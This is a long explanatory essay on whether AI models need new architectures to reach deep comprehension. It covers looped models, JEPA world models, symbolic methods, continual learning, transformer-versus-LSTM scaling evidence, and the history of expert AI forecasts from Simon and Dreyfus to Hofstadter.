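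Adding depth through recurrence helped language models a great deal with school mathematics but very little with knowledge, and the models that ran longest often did worse. If lack of depth had been the main obstacle to deep comprehension, adding it should have helped with almost everything. The results fit the view that recurrence is another efficient way to use compute, which a forecaster should count as scaling in the broad sense. They give her little reason to think it more likely that somebody has found the missing idea. She would have good reason to think so if a looped model kept improving from eight passes to 80 on problems longer and stranger than any it had trained on.

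## The case for and against needing a different architecture

A looped model still learns by predicting the next word. Several prominent critics think a model trained this way never learns some ability that comprehension requires, however deep it is. They disagree about what to change, so a forecaster who accepts that something is missing still has to judge how well each proposal has worked.

### Predicting states instead of words

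LeCun wants machines to learn a world model, which predicts what will happen next and how that would change if the machine acted differently. His design for this is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). It learns from video in three steps:

1. An encoder network turns part of a clip into a representation, a list of numbers.
2. A predictor network uses that list to guess the representation of a part it hasn't seen, such as the next second.
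3. The encoder processes the missing part as well, and training reduces the difference between the guess and the result.

The model never generates the missing frames. A language model can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. A model that has to predict pixels also uses much of its computation on details that don't matter. In an example from TuttoTech's *Meta, l’IA che prevede il mondo* (2026), a robot reaching for a cup needs the cup's position relative to its gripper but can ignore the changing light on the surface. LeCun argues that words, by contrast, contain too little information, because people rarely write down what they know about how objects behave.

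When training compares representations, the encoder can give every clip the same list of numbers, so the predictor is always right but learns nothing. Designers therefore add a rule that keeps the lists different, for example by spreading them out evenly in all directions.

If the predictor also takes actions as input, a robot can plan with it. The robot tries out several movements in the model, compares the predicted results with its goal, and carries out the best one. Meta's V-JEPA 2, with 1.2 billion parameters, learned from more than a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot data. According to TuttoTech, it completed 65 to 80 percent of pick-and-place tasks with unfamiliar objects in two laboratories where no training data had been collected. It was up to 30 times faster than Nvidia's Cosmos, partly because it doesn't predict pixels.

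Longer tasks are harder for JEPAs. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) reports a JEPA that succeeded on 89.7 percent of tasks involving physical contact, up from 28.6 percent for earlier JEPAs, but on only 46.2 percent of tasks with a long horizon, up from 10.9 percent. LeCun and four colleagues have proposed a hierarchy for such tasks, in which a higher level predicts further ahead and sets intermediate goals for the lower level.

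These results are good evidence that predicting representations is an efficient way to learn about movement. Picking up unfamiliar objects is also a small part of deep comprehension. None of the experiments tested whether a JEPA can recognise a senseless question or form a concept such as debt. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that preprints from LeCun's own circle supported the training method but found current models brittle.

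LeCun left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). The Saudi newspaper Okaz, citing TechCrunch, reports that AMI is still doing research and has announced no products or timetable.

Other builders of world models think a system should reconstruct what it predicts. PAN 2, which a university in Abu Dhabi released in November 2026, predicts changes in an internal state and then turns them back into video. WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) explains that people can then check the predictions against what happens, which is harder with a JEPA's lists of numbers.

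### Symbols and programs

Marcus wants to combine neural networks, which are good at perception and guessing, with symbolic programs, which apply explicit rules exactly. A program with the rule x + 0 = x, for instance, can apply it correctly to numbers it has never processed before. A network trained only on examples may make mistakes when the numbers are much larger than those in the examples. Marcus says in R&D World that he described this weakness in 1998 and has seen it repeatedly since. He also argues that a single architecture is unlikely to do everything, because the mind has parts that work in different ways.

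His favourite AI system is AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. It is a strange example for his argument, because it relies mostly on neural networks. It shows that a specialised system can be excellent, but not that symbols are necessary. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) supports his argument better. When it got stuck on a geometry problem, a language model suggested an extra point or line and a symbolic program worked out what followed. It solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems.

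By 2026, general language models were working with symbolic programs too. Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that an OpenAI system produced in one batch, many with proofs in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof by fixed rules. The language model came up with the proofs, and attaching a checker doesn't require a new architecture, though Marcus could fairly say that the symbolic checker is what makes the proofs trustworthy. The combination also depends on somebody stating the problem formally, which is impossible for a question that makes no sense.

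Chollet proposes program search, in which the solver writes a small program for each new problem. For a grid puzzle, it might combine basic operations such as rotating, copying and recolouring, run each combination on the examples, and keep the ones that give the right grids. A correct program can then produce the exact answer for a new grid. The search is difficult because 50 operations can form more than 15 billion sequences of six. Chollet would therefore use a neural network to suggest which programs to try.

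Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works in a similar way. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores them, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. Genewein and colleagues credit this method with faster ways to multiply matrices and with improvements to chip circuits. So guided program search can discover things people didn't know, at least when a computer can score the attempts. A language model can already do some program search by itself, as GPT-6 Astra did in the maze game.

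### Learning after training

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both think language models lack an important ability, continual learning. A model with this ability would keep learning after its release, as people do on the job.

People also learn from much less experience than AI models do. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that its writer learned to drive in about 50 supervised hours, while Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation. Comparing only driving experience is unfair, because a teenager has already spent years watching things move. Even so, at 30 miles an hour, Waymo's road miles would take 6.7 million hours, about 70 times as long as a 16-year-old has been awake. Waymo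 may not have needed all of that experience to drive well, so the gap could be smaller.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, sees another sign of the problem in AI companies paying for practice environments where models learn to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argues that this would be pointless if the companies were close to a system that learned as people do. His argument is suggestive but not decisive, because a company might pay to teach a skill now even if it expected models to learn such skills by themselves in three years.

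Today's best substitute for continual learning is memory stored outside the model's weights. Astra's game scores suggest that a model with such memory can learn a good deal during one task, which is different from getting better at a profession over several years without forgetting its other skills. Sutskever's company has no public results to judge. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that the company had raised $3 billion by that month, but that little else was known about it.

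### Who has said that new ideas are needed

The broadest evidence of opinion is a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025. Of its 475 respondents, 76 percent thought scaling current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This supports the "relatively broad consensus" that Genewein and colleagues report. However, the survey asked about AGI rather than comprehension, and respondents could count reinforcement learning for reasoning as either a current approach or a new one. It also predates most of the gains from reasoning models.

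Statements by well-known people need more care. In February 2026, when somebody asked Altman which underrated field of research resembled OpenAI in its early days, he told students at Stanford that he bet "there is another new architecture to find" and that it would be "as big of a gain as transformers were over LSTMs", according to the transcription in Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*. He added that AI models were now clever enough to help with the search.

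In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus took this as an admission that AGI requires a new architecture, but Altman didn't say that. He expected a much better design to exist, but he could still think the present one is good enough for AGI. In the same talk, he told second-year students that they would graduate into a world with AGI, according to The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026).

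Marcus also lists Hassabis, Sutskever and LeCun as people who have lost faith in pure scaling, but he doesn't quote them, and their views differ considerably. Hassabis has said that one or two breakthroughs may be missing, so scale could still account for most of the progress. Sutskever called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and said that the field was now returning to an age of research, "just with big computers". A few days later he clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements, though something important would still be missing.

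LeCun goes furthest. Before leaving Meta he said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." Many supporters of scaling could agree with that because of the word "just". *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that by July 2026 he was describing language models as a dead end. That claim is much stronger because it implies that a successor wouldn't build on them.

*Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026), published in October 2026, repeats Chollet's best-known remark, that OpenAI "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". Chollet made it in 2024, before the first reasoning models. He was complaining that leading laboratories had stopped publishing their research and that language models were drawing people away from other ideas. The remark is weak evidence of how he rates the models of 2026.

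Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, praised Marcus for pointing out the limitations of language models, and Marcus counts him as a convert. But Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" argued for general methods that make use of more computing power and against building human knowledge into machines. The essay is usually taken as an argument against Marcus's alternative, and Sutton can reject language models without accepting that alternative.

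These statements show that many leading researchers expect at least one more important idea to be needed, but not that they agree on what it is or whether it would replace or improve language models. Many of the speakers also have money at stake, LeCun in an alternative and Altman in scaling.

### The replies

Supporters of scaling answer that it still works. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*, Altman said later in 2026 that betting against scaling "feels quite misguided to me" and that some critics tie their identity to a position and can't let go. He accepted that world models matter for robotics and conceded that language models "seem much worse than people" on very long tasks that require good judgement. Transformer, though sympathetic to the search for alternatives, found little hard evidence that scaling would soon stop working.

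AI models have also overcome many obstacles that critics named, including Winograd schemas, unfamiliar grid puzzles and mazes. Other obstacles may remain, but someone who has been wrong about several should be less confident about the next one, unless she can explain why it is different.

Some mathematical arguments imply that more training can't remove certain limits. Dubach cites a proof about the computation needed for attention, which compares every token with every other, so a text twice as long takes four times the work. The proof implies that no algorithm can avoid this while computing attention exactly, if a widely believed conjecture about the difficulty of certain problems is true. This is a reason to expect designs that need less computation for very long texts, but it doesn't suggest that a transformer can't comprehend a short one.

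The most important reply is that developers can add new components to existing models. They have already added proof checkers, memory and loops to language models. World Labs, a company that builds world models, designed its latest one as a transformer. Its *Atlas* (2026) describes a model that handles text, images, video and 3D scenes and improves with more training compute, though the company is judging its own product. V-JEPA 2 also uses transformers for its encoder and predictor. LeCun mainly proposes a different training task, which developers could in principle combine with much of what they already have.

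Companies have commercial reasons to absorb new ideas into their existing models instead of starting again. OpenAI's Greg Brockman says in R&D World that maintaining two separate kinds of model is very hard when compute is limited, and that OpenAI pulled back from its video generator Sora partly for this reason. Limited compute could also hold back a promising alternative, because a company will hesitate to devote any to a design that doesn't fit its main model.

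A forecast depends heavily on whether the missing idea can be added to transformers. If so, a laboratory could test it on its best model within months and still use its data, chips and software. Otherwise, the new design may first have to catch up with ten years of work on transformers.

### What the move to transformers changed

The transformer is the best past example for measuring what a new architecture can do. It replaced the LSTM, which compresses all earlier input into a fixed-size state. A transformer keeps a separate record of each earlier token in its context window and can use any of them directly.

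Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained LSTMs and transformers on the same text, in passages of 1,024 tokens. For a given number of parameters, LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did, but they predicted later tokens less well. The transformer's advantage was therefore a specific ability to use what came much earlier in a text.

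Some readers of those curves thought that LSTMs improved with compute about as fast as transformers and merely had a worse constant. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this with small models. They set the floor of the loss at 1.9 nats and fitted a curve to the rest:

L − 1.9 = A / C^a

The table compares an LSTM, a modern transformer, and the same transformer without four improvements made after 2017. C is training compute and a is the scaling exponent. The last column, calculated from the exponents, gives the increase in compute needed to halve the removable part of the loss.

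| Network | Scaling exponent a | Compute needed to halve the removable loss |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | about 30,000 times |
| Transformer without later improvements | 0.089 | about 2,400 times |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | about 1,700 times |

The move to transformers changed the exponent. Later improvements barely affected it, so they mostly changed the constant. These exponents are lower than the 0.154 that Hoffmann and colleagues found with different data and a different tokenizer, so comparing the networks is more informative than any single number in the last column.

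The transformer has a better scaling exponent than the LSTM, so its advantage grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a fairly high loss, which small models can achieve, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the advantage was about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017. Extrapolating to 2023, they estimate that the move from LSTMs to early transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352, better proportions of text to parameters by a factor of 3.7, and smaller improvements by a factor of 2.6.

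The 2023 estimate extrapolates from transformers with at most 29 million parameters to tens of thousands of times more compute than the largest runs used. Changing the gap between the exponents by 25 percent in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, produced total gains from all improvements ranging from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold.

The set-up may also have narrowed the gap in some ways and widened it in others. The passages were only 128 tokens long, which gave transformers little chance to use their advantage on later tokens. But the LSTM's training signal reached back only 32 tokens, which may have hurt its performance, and researchers have put far less effort into learning how to scale LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech that also found transformers improved faster with compute. The change in the exponent is probably real, but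 its size is uncertain.

Much of the progress since 2017 may have come from something other than new architectures. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data explains most of the gains in efficiency, and that much of the rest comes from using a few older ideas at larger scale. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared improvements in data with improvements in model design between GPT-2 and OLMo-2, an open model. On a simple reading, which they call naive, data mattered much more. Both models are transformers, so the comparison can't show how much replacing the transformer would add.

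Gundlach and colleagues also show that one old idea can make efficiency appear to improve every year. Suppose a company trains the same kind of transformer every year with more compute. Its efficiency appears to rise by about 63 percent a year when compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but it doesn't rise at all when compared with an ordinary transformer. A smooth trend in efficiency is therefore weak evidence that researchers keep finding important ideas.

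These figures allow a rough estimate of how many years the architecture Altman is betting on could save. The compute used for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a 77-fold gain equals about three years of growth (ln 77 / ln 4.1), and a 352-fold gain equals about four. If compute only doubled each year, the same gains would equal about six and eight and a half years. An advance as large as the transformer could thus bring a forecast forward by several years, if deep comprehension required only a lower loss.

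If comprehension needs an ability that current models lack, whether a new design supplies that ability matters more than how much compute it saves. The transformer, for example, improved on earlier designs at handling long passages. Kaplan and colleagues saw this difference because they scored early and late tokens separately, and an average loss would have hidden it. Anyone testing a JEPA or a continual learner against a transformer should therefore look first at the tasks where the new design's inventors say the transformer fails.

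## How past predictions of breakthroughs turned out

Predictions about new architectures depend heavily on expert judgement. Experts have been predicting breakthroughs in AI since the 1950s, and many of their deadlines have passed. Some breakthroughs came decades late and others years early, and the people who got the dates wrong were often among the best informed in the world.

### Ten years to a chess champion

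In November 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, gave a speech to operations researchers. He predicted that within ten years a computer would prove an important new mathematical theorem, write music that critics took seriously, and become world chess champion unless the rules barred it from competing. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) is the published text of the speech, which the two men prepared together.

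The ten-year forecast period ended in 1967. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 40 years after the forecast. Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes a contemporary who laughed at the chess forecast because he "knew too much about chess", and he was right to doubt the ten-year deadline. The theorem took almost as long, until 1996, when a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for about 60 years. The music forecast is harder to score because critics disagree.

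Many of Simon's contemporaries also misjudged what a chess champion would mean. Muehlhauser (2016), a review of old AI forecasts, quotes a history of the field that says the first AI researchers saw great chess playing as the core of human intellect and expected to apply its principles to everything else once they understood it. But Deep Blue won in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second, and it couldn't do anything except play chess, so its win was not a sign that general intelligence was close.

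### The perceptron

In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, a simple neural network that adjusted its connections when it made mistakes. The US Navy, which paid for the work, demonstrated a simulation that learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence.

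Rosenblatt's own claims were also bold. In his laboratory's magazine, Rosenblatt (1958) announced that people were "about to witness the birth" of a machine that could perceive and identify its surroundings without human training. Four years later, Rosenblatt (1962) blamed the popular press for much of the hostility to his project, quoting a Tulsa headline about a Frankenstein monster. The press did exaggerate, but his own statements had given it plenty of material.

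In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple perceptrons couldn't compute certain functions, and funding for neural networks almost disappeared. Networks with several layers don't have the same limits. AlexNet, which easily beat its rivals in 2012, had several layers, as do today's language models. Rosenblatt's kind of machine was promising, but he was about half a century too early. A critic in 1970 could have been right about the limits of existing perceptrons but wrong to expect the same limits in all neural networks.

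### What other pioneers expected

I. J. Good, a mathematician and wartime codebreaker, gave several dates for a machine that could design better machines. In 1959 he guessed that it was 20 years away, give or take a factor of 1.5. In 1962 he named 1978, which was 16 years away, and in 1970 he guessed 24 years, or about 1994, give or take ten years. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

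Some of the best-known quotations from this period are less reliable than they look. In 1960 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Muehlhauser points out that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with customers, so he may not have meant human-level AI. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it. The article also got facts wrong, calling Alan Turing "Ronald" and claiming that a robot could explore the moon by itself for months when it could barely travel down a straight corridor.

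John McCarthy, who helped found the field, was much more cautious by 1977. He said AI needed conceptual breakthroughs, or "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and would take between five and 500 years. That forecast has held up, but its range was too wide to help anyone plan.

A survey from 1972 gives a fairer picture than the quotations. It asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show adult human intelligence:

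| Answer | Share | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Within 20 years | 27% | 1992 |
| In 20 to 50 years | 32% | 2022 |
| In more than 50 years | 42% | none |

By most people's standards, no computer had adult human intelligence in 2022, so about three in five of these experts predicted it too early. The largest single group, which did not expect it by then, was right.

Muehlhauser found that most researchers became cautious about predicting human-level AI in the early 1970s. The boom of the 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. In a collection of published forecasts, he found only three by individuals between 1971 and 1992 that gave a date for human-level AI, and all three were extrapolations of computer power.

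### Breakthroughs that came early

After Deep Blue's victory, people who wanted a harder test turned to the board game Go. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat people at it. Deep Blue's method would have failed at Go, because a player has about 250 legal moves at each turn, compared with about 35 in chess. But DeepMind's AlphaGo used neural networks to pick out the few moves worth examining, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Even Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, had guessed in 2014 that victory was ten years away, and it came in less than two.

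Forecasters have also underestimated language models. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had professional forecasters predict scores on several benchmarks, including MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. The best model then scored about 7 percent on MATH. The median forecast was 12.7 percent for June 2022 and 52 percent for June 2025. Google's Minerva scored 50.3 percent in June 2022, close to the median forecast for three years later. Steinhardt had been surprised by how optimistic the forecasts were.

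In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants how likely an AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The median forecast was 2.3 percent among superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, and 8.6 percent among AI specialists. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. One event can't refute a forecast of 8.6 percent, but a later panel of the institute's experts also underestimated AI on LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test. Their median forecast for its hard problems was 14 percent, and the actual score was 33 percent.

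These results are large gains in test scores, not necessarily conceptual advances. Minerva was an existing Google language model trained further on scientific and mathematical text. It wrote out its reasoning and chose the most common answer from many attempts. The forecasters had underestimated what known methods could do. Their errors are therefore a reason to raise estimates of how well larger and better trained models will do on tests, but they are much weaker evidence about how soon somebody will find a new idea.

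Other recent forecasts were too optimistic. Steinhardt's forecasters overestimated progress on a test of whether image classifiers resist deliberately misleading pictures. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists, although programs now read some kinds of scan very well. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and was thinking only of reading images.

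### Rutherford, Szilard and the Wrights

The most famous cases of people misjudging a breakthrough they were close to come from older technologies. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected a source of power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a physicist living in London, read about the speech the next day and was annoyed. Soon afterwards, by his own account while crossing a street, he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If an atom hit by one neutron released two, those two could hit two more atoms, and the number would keep doubling.

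Rutherford was right about the experiments he knew. Firing particles at atoms used far more energy than it released, because most of the particles missed. He hadn't considered a reaction that could sustain itself. Szilard had, but he didn't know which element would work, and his tests of several candidates failed. In December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to give up his patent. That month, chemists in Berlin found evidence that uranium atoms split. The first reactor ran in December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's speech.

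Wilbur Wright made a similar mistake about his own work. In 1908 he recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901, after disappointing glider trials, that people wouldn't fly for fifty years. The brothers then built a wind tunnel, found that the standard figures for lift were wrong, and flew in December 1903. Wilbur said he had distrusted himself and avoided predictions ever since. He told this story seven years later to an admiring audience, so he may have exaggerated a little.

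These stories show that even experts can be badly wrong about when a breakthrough will come. They can't show how often this happens, because people retell them for the contrast between the forecast and what followed. Many physicists and inventors must have said that something was far away and been right.

### Hofstadter changes his mind

Hofstadter, whose trick questions helped to define deep comprehension, has publicly underestimated AI for most of his career and has said so. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he predicted that programs might one day beat everyone at chess, but that they would be generally intelligent and not just chess players. Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and chess champion, had convinced him that experts win by recognising kinds of position, which a program that only searched through moves couldn't do.

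Hearst was right about how people play chess, but Deep Blue showed that a machine could win another way. The early optimists had also linked chess to general intelligence. They expected machines to master chess soon, so they thought general intelligence was near. Hofstadter thought general intelligence was remote, so he expected machines to take much longer to master chess. Today's forecasters make the same kind of assumption when they say that some test can't be passed without comprehension.

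Music worried Hofstadter more than chess did. The composer David Cope wrote a program called EMI that imitated the styles of famous composers. At the Eastman School of Music, Hofstadter had a pianist play two mazurkas, one by Chopin and one by EMI, and much of the audience, including some faculty, thought EMI's was the real Chopin. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist and Hofstadter's former student, describes a 2014 meeting at Google where he admitted he had been "dead wrong" about chess and said that AI terrified him. By the time he publicly changed his mind in 2023, he had had doubts for many years.

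In a 2022 essay in The Economist, Hofstadter concluded that GPT-3 had no concepts behind its answers. Among other questions, he and his colleague asked how many parts a violin would break into if somebody dropped a jelly bean on it, and GPT-3 answered four. It also said that President Obama didn't have a prime number of friends because he wasn't a prime number.

In the essay, he also wrote that machines were "at least decades away" from the self-knowledge he considered necessary for consciousness. He gave no date for flexible concepts or for recognising absurd questions. He added that his record of predicting the future wasn't particularly impressive, and asked readers not to hold him to his estimate. So the essay can't be counted as a failed forecast about comprehension.

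GPT-4 came out nine months later and handled his questions much better. In one informal trial in 2023, it gave sensible answers to several of them. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a well-known magazine had published the questions and a developer could have trained a model on them.

In *Doug Hofstadter*, a 2023 episode of Amy Jo Kim's podcast, Hofstadter said he had once thought machines would need hundreds of years to come anywhere near the human mind, and had never imagined they would surpass it. He now thought they might surpass it soon. Part of him thought this would take five years, part thought 20, and part had no idea. He was also surprised that deep thinking could come out of a network whose signals travel in only one direction, and he called his earlier view of such networks naive.

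He changed his mind because of his view of how words gain meaning. In the 1960s he had written a program that produced random sentences, and he decided that its words meant nothing because they weren't connected to anything in the world. He thought words gain meaning when a system uses them in a way that consistently tracks real things. By 2023 he thought that chatbots did this much of the time, so he felt obliged to grant that their words had meaning, and therefore that they had ideas and were thinking. He told Kim that they still produced nonsense, such as a "proof" by ChatGPT that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, which fails for n = 1. He also granted them some degree of consciousness, but one can accept his argument about meaning without accepting that.

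Hofstadter still had reservations about systems like GPT-4. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) reports that in July he called it a deep mistake to treat them as reliable authorities about the world. He could hold that view and still think they have some ideas, since people with ideas are often unreliable.

His reversal is weak evidence about dates, because neither the hundreds of years nor the five to 20 came from a calculation. It is better evidence about what machines could do, because he had spent decades thinking about which abilities require real concepts, and he changed his mind, though he didn't want to, when machines began to show those abilities.

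### Counting the predictions

*How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analyzed a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint when someone had given a range. The dates often differed by fifty years.

They also tested two popular jokes about AI forecasters. The first, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, turned out to be false. They could estimate the forecaster's lifespan for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those gave a date within five years of the expected death. The second, that AI is always about 20 years away, had some truth in it, since 34 of the 95 predictions named a date 16 to 25 years ahead.

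Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted result was that experts and non-experts made nearly identical predictions, which suggested that expertise was useless here. The result was a mistake, as AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, pointed out in 2016. The public spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. It had a column for how each person had arrived at the prediction, and one option was "expert authority". This label covered both experts who gave only their intuition as a reason and non-experts who relied on what experts said. It was applied to 62 predictions, the same number that Armstrong and Sotala had attributed to experts.

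The two groups in their comparison therefore both contained experts. Some people, including Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were even in both, because they had given reasons for one prediction and not for another. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong counted again with the forecasters sorted by occupation:

| Forecasters | Dates 10 to 25 years ahead | Dates more than 75 years ahead |
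|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All together | 36% | 22% |

People working on AGI were the most optimistic, and people outside the field were the most pessimistic. This doesn't show that either group was more accurate. Someone who believes AGI is near has more reason to work on it, so AGI researchers' optimism may have led to their expertise rather than come from it.

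Only two findings from the original study still hold. The predicted dates vary widely, and every group except the outsiders tended to name a date 10 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed by 2012 followed much the same pattern. If people in every decade say human-level AI will arrive "in 20 years", most of them must be wrong, because it can arrive only once. But the last of them may be right. A 2011 prediction that human-level AI was 10 to 25 years away covers the years 2021 to 2036, so it is still open.

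The sample is also narrow. Muehlhauser sorted an edited version of the collection, with 65 predictions, and found that about 70 percent came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The collectors worked with an institute that had ties to those futurists, so they gathered the predictions that were easiest for them to find. They might have collected quite different ones if they had known more machine-learning researchers.

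Most early AI papers don't mention dates. Researchers who expected slow progress had little reason to publish forecasts saying so, and journalists had little reason to print them. Famous failures are therefore over-represented among the predictions people remember, and using them to estimate how often experts are wrong would make experts look worse than they are. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, looked at organised long-range forecasting exercises, which should suffer less from this problem. It couldn't learn much from them because the forecasts were often too vague to score, seldom came with probabilities, and usually had no simple baseline for comparison.

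### Dartmouth and Dreyfus

Old forecasts can also look more foolish than they were, since everyone now knows the answer. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, tried to judge several by what people knew at the time. (The paper repeats the mistaken finding about experts, which AI Impacts had not yet corrected, but its case studies don't depend on it.)

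The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name, predicted that ten researchers would make a significant advance in one summer on at least one problem such as making machines use language, form concepts or improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues think this would have seemed the most reliable forecast available, because the four organisers included Minsky, McCarthy and Claude Shannon, who founded information theory. The organisers had also divided the problem into parts and understood that a computer couldn't simply try every possibility.

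The organisers had some warning that their proposal was too optimistic. The IBM 701, which one of them had designed, had 73,728 bits of memory, or about 9 kilobytes. Such a machine could think only if the brain wastes nearly all of its capacity. The organisers could also describe only small parts of language and thought in formal rules, and they assumed that the rest would follow. Armstrong and colleagues wrote in 2014 that nobody had completed any of the proposal's tasks. Machines now use language fluently, so the proposal looks less absurd than it did in 2014, but its date was wrong by more than sixty years.

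In "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", a 1965 report for RAND, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus described a cycle in which researchers had an early success, made grand claims, and then ran into unexpected difficulties. He predicted that the optimism of the 1960s would fade as well. He thought computers would struggle with ambiguous language because people understand a sentence from its context and recognise objects without consciously following rules.

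Armstrong and colleagues find this astonishingly prescient for someone with no background in computing. Muehlhauser had expected little from a philosopher who wrote his dissertation on Heidegger, but he judged the report largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He adds that AI researchers hardly answered it and often misrepresented it when they did. He suspects he would have found it persuasive at the time, but says he can't know.

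Dreyfus's conclusions went too far. He wrote that computers might be near the limit of what they could do, that nothing could then be done directly towards building intelligent machines, and that in the long run people would have to consider machines that weren't digital. By 2014, digital computers were beating everyone at chess and translating most texts at least intelligibly. Muehlhauser defends Dreyfus in part, because elsewhere in his report "digital computer" evidently means a computer programmed with explicit symbolic rules, as was usual in the 1960s. On that reading, Dreyfus was right about programming with explicit rules but careless in stating how widely his argument applied.

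One can divide current criticisms of language models the same way. LeCun first said that scaling them won't be enough by itself, which is a claim about a method, like the part of Dreyfus's case that held up. He later called them a dead end, a claim as sweeping as the part of Dreyfus's case that failed. The comparison doesn't settle whether LeCun is right, but it is a reason to give his broader claim a lower probability.

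### Claims that fared better

Shannon made some of the best forecasts of the period. He mostly left out dates, and the following predictions were close to what happened. In 1961 he said that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a different type of computer, in which groups of components work together and no component has a simple job of its own. That describes neural networks well, although they turned out to run on digital machines. In 1963 he wrote that first-rate translation would require a computer to have some notion of meaning, and that this might take a long time and significant innovation. He also expected no spectacular results from simulated nerve cells within a decade or two, unless brain research produced a breakthrough.

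Forecasts based on steady trends have also done fairly well. In 1999 Kurzweil published many predictions for 2009, mostly by projecting the growth of computing power and guessing how people would use it. Armstrong and colleagues split them into 172 statements and had nine volunteers judge them, with two years' grace. Of 531 judgements, 42 percent were "true" or "weakly true", 46 percent were "false" or "weakly false", and the rest were undecided. That is respectable for claims as specific as Kurzweil's. He rated himself much higher, counting 102 of 108 predictions correct in one review and 127 of 147 in another. Armstrong and colleagues reasonably trust his trend lines more than his judgement. But forecasters can't use a trend in computing power to predict when machines will comprehend unless more computing power is all the machines need.

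Experts also seem better at predicting which areas of AI will advance fastest than at predicting when. Levermore (2023) checked forecasts AI researchers made in a 2016 survey and found modest evidence that they put the areas in roughly the right order. Text generation and coding advanced faster than they expected, and game playing and robotics advanced more slowly. A forecaster might therefore do better to predict which abilities involved in deep comprehension will come first than to name a year for all of them.

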